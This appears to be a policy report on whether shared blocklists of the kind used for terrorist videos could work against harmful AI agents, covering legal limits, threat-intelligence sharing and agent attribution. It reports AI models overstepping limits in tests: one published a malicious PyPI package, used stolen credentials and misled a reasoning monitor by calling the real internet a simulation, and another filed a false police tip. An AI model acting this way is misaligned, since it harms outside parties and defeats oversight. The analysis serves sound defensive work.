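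Companies also cannot count on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the US law that protects moderation, if their motive is commercial. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court held that section 230 did not protect a security company from a claim that it had blocked a competitor's programs to harm the competitor. In the OnlyFans lawsuit, the performers alleged something similar about a terrorism list but never proved it.

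### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government. If platform B scans uploads for its own reasons and reports what it finds, police can generally use the report. If platform B scans as the government's agent, its search needs the same justification as a police search, and without it a court may exclude the evidence.

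A scheme can fail this test even if it is formally voluntary. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railways to test certain workers for drugs and alcohol. It treated the tests as government searches because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests, and claimed a right to the results.

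US law on child abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find while stating that they have no duty to look. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google's hash matching was a private search, since a duty to report is not a duty to search. But the organization that receives a report may not count as private. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and an analyst at NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports, opened the email and all four images. The court treated NCMEC as part of the government or its agent, because of its special legal duties and powers, and held that its search went beyond AOL's.

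Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that matches a known hash when nobody at the company has opened it. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court ruled that a detective did not need one. A Google employee had earlier viewed an image with the same hash, and the court thought the match made it virtually certain what Miller's file showed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court rejected that reasoning on similar facts, because the employee had seen someone else's copy, nobody at Google had opened Wilson's files, and the officer who opened them learned more than the match had revealed. A third court agreed with *Wilson* on this point in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

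A consortium widens the gap because the person who watched the film works for platform A, while the suspect's copy is on platform B. If the match is perceptual, it is also less certain that the two files show the same thing. Platform B can protect users and avoid most of this difficulty for prosecutions by having its own reviewer open the upload before reporting it, since police can then usually view what the reviewer saw.

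Removal raises a parallel issue under the First Amendment, which prevents the government, but not companies, from suppressing lawful speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf. Officials may still try to persuade companies, but it is hard to prove whether they used persuasion or coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also in 2024, the Court threw out a case about federal contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs had not shown that those contacts, rather than the platforms' own judgement, caused the removals. It did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

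### Why a username is harder to share than a hash

Data protection law applies to information about an identifiable person. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a username or email address usually qualifies. Platform A needs a legal basis before it sends one to platform B. This is often a "legitimate interest", which requires platform A to show that the sharing is necessary for that interest and that the person's rights don't outweigh the interest. Both companies must keep the information accurate and limit how long they hold it, and they must generally tell the person about it. If a tag marks the account's owner as a suspected offender, stricter rules on data about crimes can apply.

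The hash of a propaganda film avoids most of this because it contains no user data. In September 2025 the EU's highest court confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of direct identifiers may be personal data for a company that can link it back to someone, but not for a recipient that cannot. The platform that shares the hash may still know who uploaded the film, but a platform that receives it cannot tell from the hash.

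The advantage has limits. A hash of an intimate image concerns the person shown, and a perceptual hash may be enough to reconstruct a blurred version of the image. Once platform B finds a match, its record that a particular user uploaded a listed file is personal data about that user, even though the hash was not.

In the US, the Stored Communications Act generally stops providers from disclosing the contents of users' messages, but lets them give other account records to anyone except a government body. A platform could therefore often share a username with another platform more easily than with the police. Sharing the conversation that shows why the account is dangerous would usually require a specific exception, so the other platform may receive an accusation without the evidence for it.

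### What keeps a consortium lawful

Each member has to decide for itself whether to remove listed material, and be able to prove that the decision was its own. Platform B should record which of its own rules a film broke. If it records only that the film was on the list, the removal looks like an agreement between companies to competition lawyers and like an unexamined accusation to the user. The consortium shouldn't punish members for leaving listed material online, and its meetings should cover only safety. The Global Network Initiative's discussion of hash databases in October 2025 took place under an antitrust policy.

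A consortium's purpose also has to stay narrow enough to justify the sharing. Data protection law limits the reuse of information collected for one purpose for another, and a competition law defence based on stopping terrorist footage would not cover a list that grew to include unpopular politics or rivals' customers. A consortium that wants to cover a new type of harm is safer starting a separate list, with its own criteria and its own decision about what data it needs.

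Governments can send tips, but they shouldn't choose entries or tell members to search. Public regulation is more accountable than a private request from an official, since a parliament can reject a code and a court can review it. Still, if Congress required US companies to match uploads against a shared list, defendants would argue that every match was a government search, which could make some offenders harder to convict.

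## How companies share warnings about cyberattacks and AI misuse

Security teams at banks, hospitals and technology companies have exchanged warnings about hackers for decades. Some of what they share, such as hashes of known malicious files, resembles the contents of GIFCT's database. But much of what they share about attacks goes out of date quickly because hackers react to being blocked. If a company blocks a hacker's server, for example, the hacker can rent another one the same day.

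### From one bank's attack to another bank's firewall

Suppose an employee at a bank opens an email attachment that installs malicious software. The bank's security team finds that the program came from a newly registered web domain and sends stolen data to a server at a particular network address. Another bank could look for the program's hash, the domain and the address, which security specialists call indicators of compromise.

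The bank can pass the indicators to an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a membership body for a single industry. In 1998, the US government began encouraging industries to set up these centres, and finance, health care and information technology all have one. Companies can also download free lists of indicators or buy them from security firms.

Software can use these warnings automatically only if companies write them in a common format. The usual one is STIX, which the US Department of Homeland Security developed with MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Companies exchange the warnings through a companion protocol, TAXII, either by storing them on a server for others to collect or by sending them to subscribers.

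Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, reproduce a STIX record from November 2014 about a server that controlled malicious software. It contains:

- a title and a type, "IP Watchlist"
- the server's network address
- the name of the malicious software
- a rule that a traffic-inspection program can use to spot connections to the server
- the name of the organisation that produced the record

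A recipient can load the address into its firewall, which then blocks connections to the server or raises an alarm. Nobody at the company has to read the record first, whereas GIFCT expects a person to review each match. Automatic blocking is fast, but a wrong entry can cut a company off from a legitimate website.

Network addresses also change hands. When a hacker gives up a server, the hosting company may assign its address to an innocent customer. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues treated addresses without a stated expiry date as valid for 30 days. The lists of file hashes they studied only ever grew, because a malicious file doesn't become harmless.

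### How little the lists overlap

Li and colleagues compared 47 lists of suspicious network addresses and eight lists of malicious file hashes, mainly using data from December 2017 to July 2018. Some came from ThreatExchange, the Meta system on which Lantern also runs. To measure what list A offers a company that already has list B, they calculated the share of A's entries that are missing from B:

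Differential contribution = entries in A but not in B / all entries in A

If A has 1,000 addresses and 900 of them are missing from B, the result is 0.9. A few lists overlapped heavily, but most did not, and a second set of data collected two years apart from the first gave much the same result. The lists varied greatly in size. Among lists of computers scanning the internet for weaknesses, one had 361,004 addresses and another had 1,572.

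*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether expensive lists overlap more, at least when they cover the same hackers, using data from two leading security vendors. Vendors at this level charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year and forbid customers to share the data, so one of the researchers got access by working as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both.

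Both vendors claimed to track 22 of the same hacking groups. On average, 2.8 per cent of the network addresses, 4.0 per cent of the domains and 2.5 per cent of the file hashes linked to those groups appeared in both vendors' data. Disagreements about which group was behind an attack could explain part of the gap, but the overlap was also small when the researchers compared the vendors' indicators from late 2018 regardless of group. The second vendor's list was about ten times as long as the first's. It included 13 per cent of the first vendor's indicators, while the first vendor's list included 1.3 per cent of the second's. Less than 1 per cent of either vendor's indicators appeared in any of four free lists.

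The low overlap between the vendors is a reason to pool indicators. If two lists have almost nothing in common, a company that has one of them gains many new entries from the other. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026), which tested only free sources, draws the opposite conclusion, that paid lists would add little. However, low overlap also suggests that even the combined list misses many attacks, and a new entry is useful only if the hacker goes on to attack the company that receives it.

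### Delays, errors and the analyst's time

When both vendors in Bouwman's study listed the same indicator, the second added it more than a month after the first on average, though this result is based on only 44 indicators. A security manager at an oil and gas company told the researchers that warnings from other companies in the sector often arrived before those from the paid vendors.

Jin and colleagues examined about six million STIX records that ten public sources had shared between October 2014 and April 2023. Malicious web addresses were shared fastest. About 72 per cent appeared in the STIX data on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links with many security products. File indicators were significantly slower to appear. This delay matters because earlier research cited by Jin and colleagues found that 54 per cent of malicious programs are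 active for only a day. These comparisons show which database listed a threat first, but not how long the attack had been under way.

The public sources shared an average of 2,063 distinct records a day, while AV-TEST, a security institute, registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. The figures are not directly comparable, because many new programs are variants of old ones and private groups share records that were unavailable to the study. Even so, nobody could rely on the public records alone.

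Jin and colleagues also found incorrect information in 19 per cent of the data about threat actors, the people or groups behind attacks. The researchers were checking whether producers had filled in the fields as the standard intends, so the figure doesn't measure how many accusations were false. Only 0.09 per cent of indicators included a rule that software could use to detect an attack. STIX can describe a hacker's methods in detail, but malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90 per cent of the data.

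Customers may not mind short lists. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid services and found that they cared most about saving analysts' time. They preferred a small, carefully chosen list to a long one that produced many false alarms, and worried much less about the attacks a short list would miss. The interviews can't show how common this view is, but they suggest that members could start ignoring a consortium that sends them too much.

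### What AI developers tell each other

An AI developer can see parts of an attack that a bank can't. If someone uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the developer has the account details and the conversation, and can close the account. The person can then open another with a competitor that has no record of the first.

AI developers can warn competitors by publishing reports. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists eight reports that OpenAI issued between February 2024 and October 2025 on malicious uses of its models, covering phishing, malicious software and influence campaigns. But hackers can read public reports too, so a developer has good reason to leave out the details that would best help other companies recognise those hackers.

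The Frontier Model Forum gives large developers a private channel. It is an industry-funded nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions
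- threats to the models, including the people behind them, their methods and technical indicators
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

Companies may use the shared information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. For example, a company may test its own model against a jailbreak shared by a competitor, train the model to resist that jailbreak, or build profiles of threat actors.

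The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity questions that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. It says the exchange has made members' models safer but does not publish how many warnings they sent or what recipients did with them. Outsiders therefore know much less about this exchange than about GIFCT's, which at least publishes the size of its database.

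The agreement covers less than its list of topics suggests. The forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or to manipulate them. This clearly includes a jailbreak that turns an agent into a hacking tool, but it may not include a report that someone's agent is defrauding online shops. The shops could not receive such a report anyway. In May 2026 the forum was still working to extend the exchange beyond its members, starting with other leading AI developers.

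Developers also appear to share information about particular accounts and patterns of use. One concern is adversarial distillation, in which a company sends a competitor's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, against the competitor's rules. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical indicators of such campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging detection methods and information about rule violations through the forum. If this second-hand account is right, the exchange resembles Lantern's more than GIFCT's, but the companies are protecting their own products as well as the public.

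MITRE runs a broader exchange, the AI Incident Sharing initiative, for attacks on AI systems and failures in them. It launched in October 2024 with more than 15 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can submit an incident. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the record with a trusted group, whose members can check their own systems for the same weakness. The record describes how an attack worked, so recipients can't simply match it against their traffic as they would a server's address.

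### Government plans for an AI sharing centre

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the task to the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said talks with industry were continuing and he didn't know when the centre would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

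Companies already had a way to tell the government about AI security incidents. In January, CISA (2025) published a playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its existing partnership with industry. Partners voluntarily report incidents or weaknesses, and CISA analyses each report, adds what it knows and decides who to share it with.

Some of the people who run existing channels doubt that a new centre is the best answer. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, calls for using the existing centres. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. Both organisations have an interest in that conclusion. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues instead for a new AI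 threat fusion centre.

Legal uncertainty could hold back either kind of channel. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give the government. The Department of Homeland Security recently revived a council where it discusses threats with operators of critical infrastructure, but the new council lacks the liability protection that its predecessor offered. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the organization's chief security officer says companies relied on that protection to speak candidly.

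### Malicious tools and signed agents

Agents often rely on add-on tools that strangers have written and posted in public registries. A malicious tool can steal passwords from the computer the agent runs on, or contain written instructions that lead the agent to steal them. Because a tool is a file, companies can list it much as they list propaganda films.

The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has run a public database of malicious software packages since 2023. Each entry gives a package's name and the affected versions. A company's software can check the database before installing a package and refuse any that is listed. The database covers ordinary software as well as packages that agents use.

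ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, began checking its add-ons with VirusTotal in February 2026, after researchers found hundreds of malicious ones. The registry computes a cryptographic hash of each add-on and looks it up. If VirusTotal has no record of the hash, VirusTotal's software analyses the add-on's contents, which is needed to catch altered copies of a malicious add-on. The registry then approves the add-on, attaches a warning or blocks it. OpenClaw's developers warned that cleverly hidden instructions could still get through.

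Websites face a different problem, because they usually can't tell whose agent is visiting. A program can copy the name that another company's agent gives. Web Bot Auth, a method that the internet company Cloudflare began promoting in 2025, uses cryptographic signatures to prevent this:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request to a website with the secret key.
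3. The website uses the published key to confirm that the request came from that operator.
4. The website decides whether to admit the agent, limit what it can do or turn it away.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests using Web Bot Auth. The signature identifies the operator but doesn't show whether the agent is behaving well, and a harmful agent can visit a website without signing its requests. Web Bot Auth also gives websites no way to warn each other about a signed agent that has misbehaved, although a signature would make such warnings much more precise.

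### Reporting what an agent did

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Other developers then found similar incidents of their own. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from that September, notes that California officials did not think the Hugging Face incident met the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules did not require it to share the lessons with other developers.

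The most detailed proposal for filling this gap is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft on 4 August 2026, with contributors including Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report when an AI system gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, exposed confidential information or kept probing a real target after its operator had become suspicious. They would have to report these incidents even if the agent had believed it was in a simulation, and would also report certain near misses.

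The draft sets several deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish preliminary findings, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

Members would keep the agent's prompts and records of its actions, the tools it used and its permissions. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. It might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies could run on their own systems, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE is modelled on a confidential system that NASA runs for reporting aviation safety problems, so it is designed more for learning from accidents than for stopping an active agent.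 Only the direct notices to affected organisations would be fast enough for that.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks reports of near misses would be the most valuable, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) also quotes him as saying that agent failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". A recipient might therefore learn what to watch for but get nothing its software could look up.

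Companies may hesitate to report their own mistakes, and the draft offers no formal legal protection to those that do. An Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been very little pushback, but supporting a draft is easier than handing over records of an embarrassing break-in. GovAI recommends that governments test safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

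SAFE would also depend on someone knowing about the agent and being willing to report it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers open models. It cites a University of Toronto experiment in which a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, used freely available AI models to adapt its strategy. A criminal who released such a worm would not join SAFE, and no AI developer would have an account to close, but the owners of the infected computers could still report what they saw.

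The table covers the schemes with the most direct bearing on agents.

| Scheme | Status | Signal | What a recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Running among six companies since 2025 | Jailbreaks, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Improves its own safeguards and detection |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Running since 2024 | Anonymised account of an incident | Checks its systems for the same weakness |
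| US AI-ISAC | Planned, with no launch date as of February 2026 | AI security threats, details undecided | Undecided |
| Malicious package database | Running since 2023 | Package name and version | Refuses to install the package |
| ClawHub checks | Running since February 2026 | Hash and analysis of an add-on | Approves it, warns users or blocks it |
| Web Bot Auth | In use since 2025 | Operator's signature on a request | Admits, limits or refuses the agent |
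| SAFE | Proposed in August 2026 | Incident and near-miss reports | Adopts the recommended protections |

As of early December 2026, none of these schemes matches GIFCT in scope. None gives many kinds of online service a shared list of harmful agents or their operators, with common inclusion rules and an emergency procedure. SAFE would have the broadest membership, but the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still describes it as a request for comments.

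## Where the model fits harmful AI agents and where it breaks

A shared list of harmful agents would have to meet the same conditions as a shared list of terrorist videos. Members need something stable to fingerprint and enough agreement on what is harmful. Someone must be able to act on a match, and the warning has to arrive before most of the harm is done. Members must be able to tolerate false matches, and people must be able to appeal them. Contributors have to be trustworthy, and enough companies have to take part.

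The first condition is the hardest to meet. A propaganda film must stay recognisable to its audience, so people who re-upload it can crop it or add a logo but can't change much of what viewers see. Perceptual hashing relies on that limit. An agent that steals passwords has no audience and doesn't need to resemble earlier agents that did the same. This suggests that a signal about an agent will stay useful only if it records something that the agent or its operator can't change without giving up their goal. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar principle to trace agents to their operators.

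### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | Example | How an offender can change it | Who can act on a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact file | Malicious package, tool description, model weights | Edit the file | Registries, hosts and anyone about to install it |
| Credential or domain | Stolen access key, server that collects stolen data | Rent another server; a stolen key is harder to replace | The key's owner, hosting companies, network operators |
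| Operator account | Customer account with an AI developer | Open another account | AI developers and payment companies |
| Conduct | Signing up with many email providers, then publishing code | Take different steps | Mainly the developer, which can see the whole session |

The hash-sharing model fits malicious packages best. The attack works only if other people install the file, so the attacker has to distribute copies, and almost nobody except a security researcher has a good reason to install one. A match therefore needs much less context to interpret than a match on an execution video, which a journalist might also post.

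Other files are less suitable. The owner of a tool can replace its description, the text an agent reads to learn what the tool does, after a registry has approved it. A company that hosts model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can hash the files and refuse any that are listed. But rounding the numbers to shrink the model, or training it a little further, changes the hashes. Most open models also have many lawful users, so listing weights makes sense only for models built to do harm.

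A stolen access key is unusually stable because the thief can't invent another key that opens the same system. Once the owner knows it was stolen, they can easily cancel it. Putting the key itself on a shared list would give it to every member, so companies should tell the owner directly or share only a hash.

Accounts are the signal AI developers are best placed to exchange. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who combined Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Each developer presumably saw only the part of the operation that ran on its own model. If the operator used the same email address or payment card for both accounts, a warning from one developer could have helped the other find the account on its own service, as Lantern's signals helped Block find Cash App accounts.

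The hash-sharing model fits agents' conduct worst. An agent that fails to guess a password can look for a flaw in the website instead and still take the same data. A rule that describes only one of these methods misses the other, and a rule broad enough to cover both will also match a lot of ordinary work.

### A malicious package on PyPI

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real companies during a test. The model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's two accounts of the incident give this sequence:

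1. The model found a document that told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It planned to publish malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the target to install it.
2. It needed an email address to register. It tried many providers, searched for a phone number to verify an account, and tried without success to get money to pay for one.
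3. It found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package.
4. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them were scanners that security companies use to test new software. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.
5. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

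Anthropic identified this and two other incidents on 24 July 2026, notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and gave PyPI the relevant indicators. The two organisations it had reached by the end of the month had not detected the activity. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the upload, so outsiders can't calculate how long its staff took to notice it.

The next table lists what companies could have shared. Its entries are inferred from Anthropic's account, which doesn't cover what PyPI recorded or whether PyPI warned anyone.

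| Signal | Who could have shared it first | Who could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Package name and hashes | PyPI, about an hour after publication | Companies that had installed the package, and other registries |
| Address to which the code sent stolen credentials | PyPI or a security company that analysed the code | The company whose scanner had leaked them |
| PyPI account and email domain | PyPI | Other registries |
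| Record of the whole session | Anthropic, once someone looked | Anthropic and its testing partner |

The package name would probably have been a better signal than the hashes. Each of the three versions of the code had a different cryptographic hash, but the plan depended on the target installing a package with that exact name, so the model couldn't change the name without abandoning the plan.

A warning that PyPI sent when it removed the package might have reached the security company before the intrusion or only after it. Anthropic's September reassessment of the incidents gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the timing. The session contained 1,881 actions, and the runs covered in the reassessment lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, or 19 to 65 seconds per action. The model began publishing the package around action 1,395 and had finished using the stolen credentials by about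 action 1,560. At an even pace, those 165 actions took between 50 minutes and three hours.

The earlier part of the session left much more time. The model settled on its plan before action 70, then took roughly 1,300 actions, or 7 to 24 hours at the same pace, to reach the point of publication. Several email and phone services must have seen parts of this, but none had much reason for alarm because people often fail to complete sign-ups. Combining their records would have required something like Lantern, and these companies currently have no such arrangement.

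A shared list could have blocked the package but not the agent, which carried on after PyPI acted. Only Anthropic or the testing partner could have ended the session, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that PyPI knew whose agent it was.

### Finding out whose agent it is

The victim of a harmful agent sees the harm but not the account behind it, while the developer sees the account but not what the agent does to others. Chocron and colleagues call this the problem of agent attribution. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the victim detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its own test. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene, so the connection emerged only when the two investigations met.

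Their solution is to plant a marker, which they call a canary:

1. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, places a distinctive code in something the agent is about to read.
2. It notes when the agent read the text and sends the code and a narrow time window to the AI developer.
3. The developer searches its logs for that window. If the code appears, the developer has found the session and the account.

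An operator can defeat this by rewriting incoming text before the model reads it. In such cases, the researchers use the content itself as the marker, such as an unusual combination of subject, layout and style on a web page. The operator can't remove those features without removing information the agent needs for its task. The researchers report near-perfect detection with simple codes when the operator isn't trying to hide, and say the content-based markers still worked despite attempts to evade them.

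PyPI could, in principle, have put such a code in the email that confirms a new account, which an agent registering there has to read. It would first have needed a reason to suspect an agent, and then have had to ask each large developer in turn. The narrow time window matters because developers' logs are enormous. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and still missed a fourth incident, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look.

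### Why the conduct itself was hard to describe

Anthropic also re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the original session. In runs that started just before the model committed to the upload, it took actions outside its test environment about 45 per cent of the time. So even the same model with the same history behaves differently from one run to the next, and the description "took actions outside its test environment" would match fewer than half of these repeats.

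The model's written reasoning would have been a poor signal too, because it repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reads this reasoning afterwards, the monitor missed the incident because it treated that description as true. Anthropic's monitors that watch and block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. They run inside the developer's systems and can follow a session from the start, whereas a registry or an email provider sees only a few steps.

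Reports of conduct can still prompt an investigation. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and found its three incidents the next day. It had only an account of what had gone wrong elsewhere, with no indicator to match against its records.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The second case left even less to fingerprint. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on random web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal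 data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit using forms.

The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the tip was submitted. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip and nine days after Anthropic found it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

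A consortium would have had almost nothing to list. The agent used no malicious file or stolen key, and it left no name or contact details. A hash of the tip's text would not have matched a tip about another murder, which would name a different street. The operator was a major AI developer running a test, so listing it or its network could have blocked a lot of harmless traffic. The police department also didn't know there was anything to report.

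Anthropic could have acted at once if it had been watching the test, or prevented the tip by banning form submissions. A signature that identified the agent's operator would have let the police contact Anthropic the next morning, but only if someone had read a message in the spam folder and found it suspicious.

Other agencies received similar submissions. Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August, according to Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department processed none of them. If Anthropic had noticed the May application and stopped its tests from submitting forms, it might have prevented both the July tip and the August applications. This assumes that similar tests produced all of these submissions, which the published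 accounts don't establish. Either way, Anthropic's staff needed an alert based on the company's own logs.

### Agreement on what is harmful

GIFCT began with a United Nations sanctions list, and its members still disagree about what counts as glorification. There is no equivalent list for harmful agents, and whether an action is harmful often depends on whether someone gave permission. A security company that tests a bank's defences under contract does the same things as a thief. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An observer could not have told from the traffic whether the company had agreed to the attack.

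Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that covers the police tip, groups a wide range of model actions into four categories. One category is exploiting a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, which most companies would want on a list. Another is using link-shortening services to get around limits in the model's own browsing tool, which few outsiders would consider a threat.

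Commercial conflicts make agreement even harder. A shop may consider it abusive for an agent to check its prices every minute, while the agent's operator considers it ordinary competition. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. The harm comes from the volume of requests, so companies would have to agree on a limit. A consortium could avoid most of these arguments by starting with malicious code and stolen credentials, but it would then leave out most harmful agent behavior.

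### How much of the network has to take part

Hash-sharing for harmful content can tolerate partial membership. Platforms outside GIFCT may host a video, but each member that uses the hash protects its own users. Whether the same is true for agents depends on how easily one service can replace another.

Suppose an agent needs an email address from any one of ten providers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a listed agent. If the providers decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so an agent that tries every one has about a 65 per cent chance of getting an address. These figures are invented, but Mythos 5 found its disposable email service by the same kind of search.

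A package registry is different because the victim chooses it. If the victim installs software only from PyPI, the agent gains nothing by switching to a less careful registry, so one participating registry can protect everyone who relies on it. A consortium for agents should therefore recruit registries, payment companies and large AI developers before trying to sign up thousands of websites.

Developers are a promising group because there are few of them and many capable agents depend on their models. But an agent that runs an open model on its operator's own computers has no developer account to close, and Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method. Organisations other than developers also run risky tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by Claude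 Mythos 5 during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A consortium made up only of companies would miss operators like this.

### Contributors who might poison the list

The performers in the OnlyFans lawsuit never proved that anyone had used GIFCT's database against a rival. Companies would be more tempted to misuse a shared database of harmful agents this way. An online marketplace that wants shoppers to browse its site themselves has a commercial reason to report shopping agents as abusive, and AI developers would be reporting on their competitors' products.

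Outsiders could also get an innocent agent listed. They could copy its name, though signed requests would prevent this. Signing would not stop an attacker from hiding instructions in a web page that cause a company's real agent to misbehave where a consortium member would see it. The member's report would be accurate, but listing the agent would punish the victim of the attack. This scenario is an inference from known attacks on agents, not a documented case of list poisoning.

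How well a consortium resists false reports depends on the type of signal. Anyone who has a package can hash it, run it safely and check whether it steals passwords. But a second company can't check a claim about an account or a sequence of actions without seeing private logs. The consortium could require at least two independent reports before listing an account, although that would slow its response during an attack.

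### What a wrong listing costs

When a platform wrongly hides a post, the author loses an audience for a while, which can matter a great deal if the post is news. A business may be unable to take orders or pay suppliers if several services wrongly block an agent it relies on. An agent that stops halfway can also leave a task incomplete, with a payment made but no booking.

Whether to block depends on how likely the listing is to be right. Call that probability p, the harm a correct block prevents H, and the cost of a wrong block C. Blocking is worthwhile on average if

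p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + H)

In this invented example, a retailer's agent earns $4,000 an hour, an appeal takes 12 hours, and a harmful agent would do $10,000 of damage. A wrong block costs $48,000, so p has to be above 48,000 / 58,000, or 83 per cent. If the service pauses the agent for half an hour while a person checks, a wrong pause costs $2,000 and the threshold falls to 17 per cent, as long as the pause also prevents the damage.

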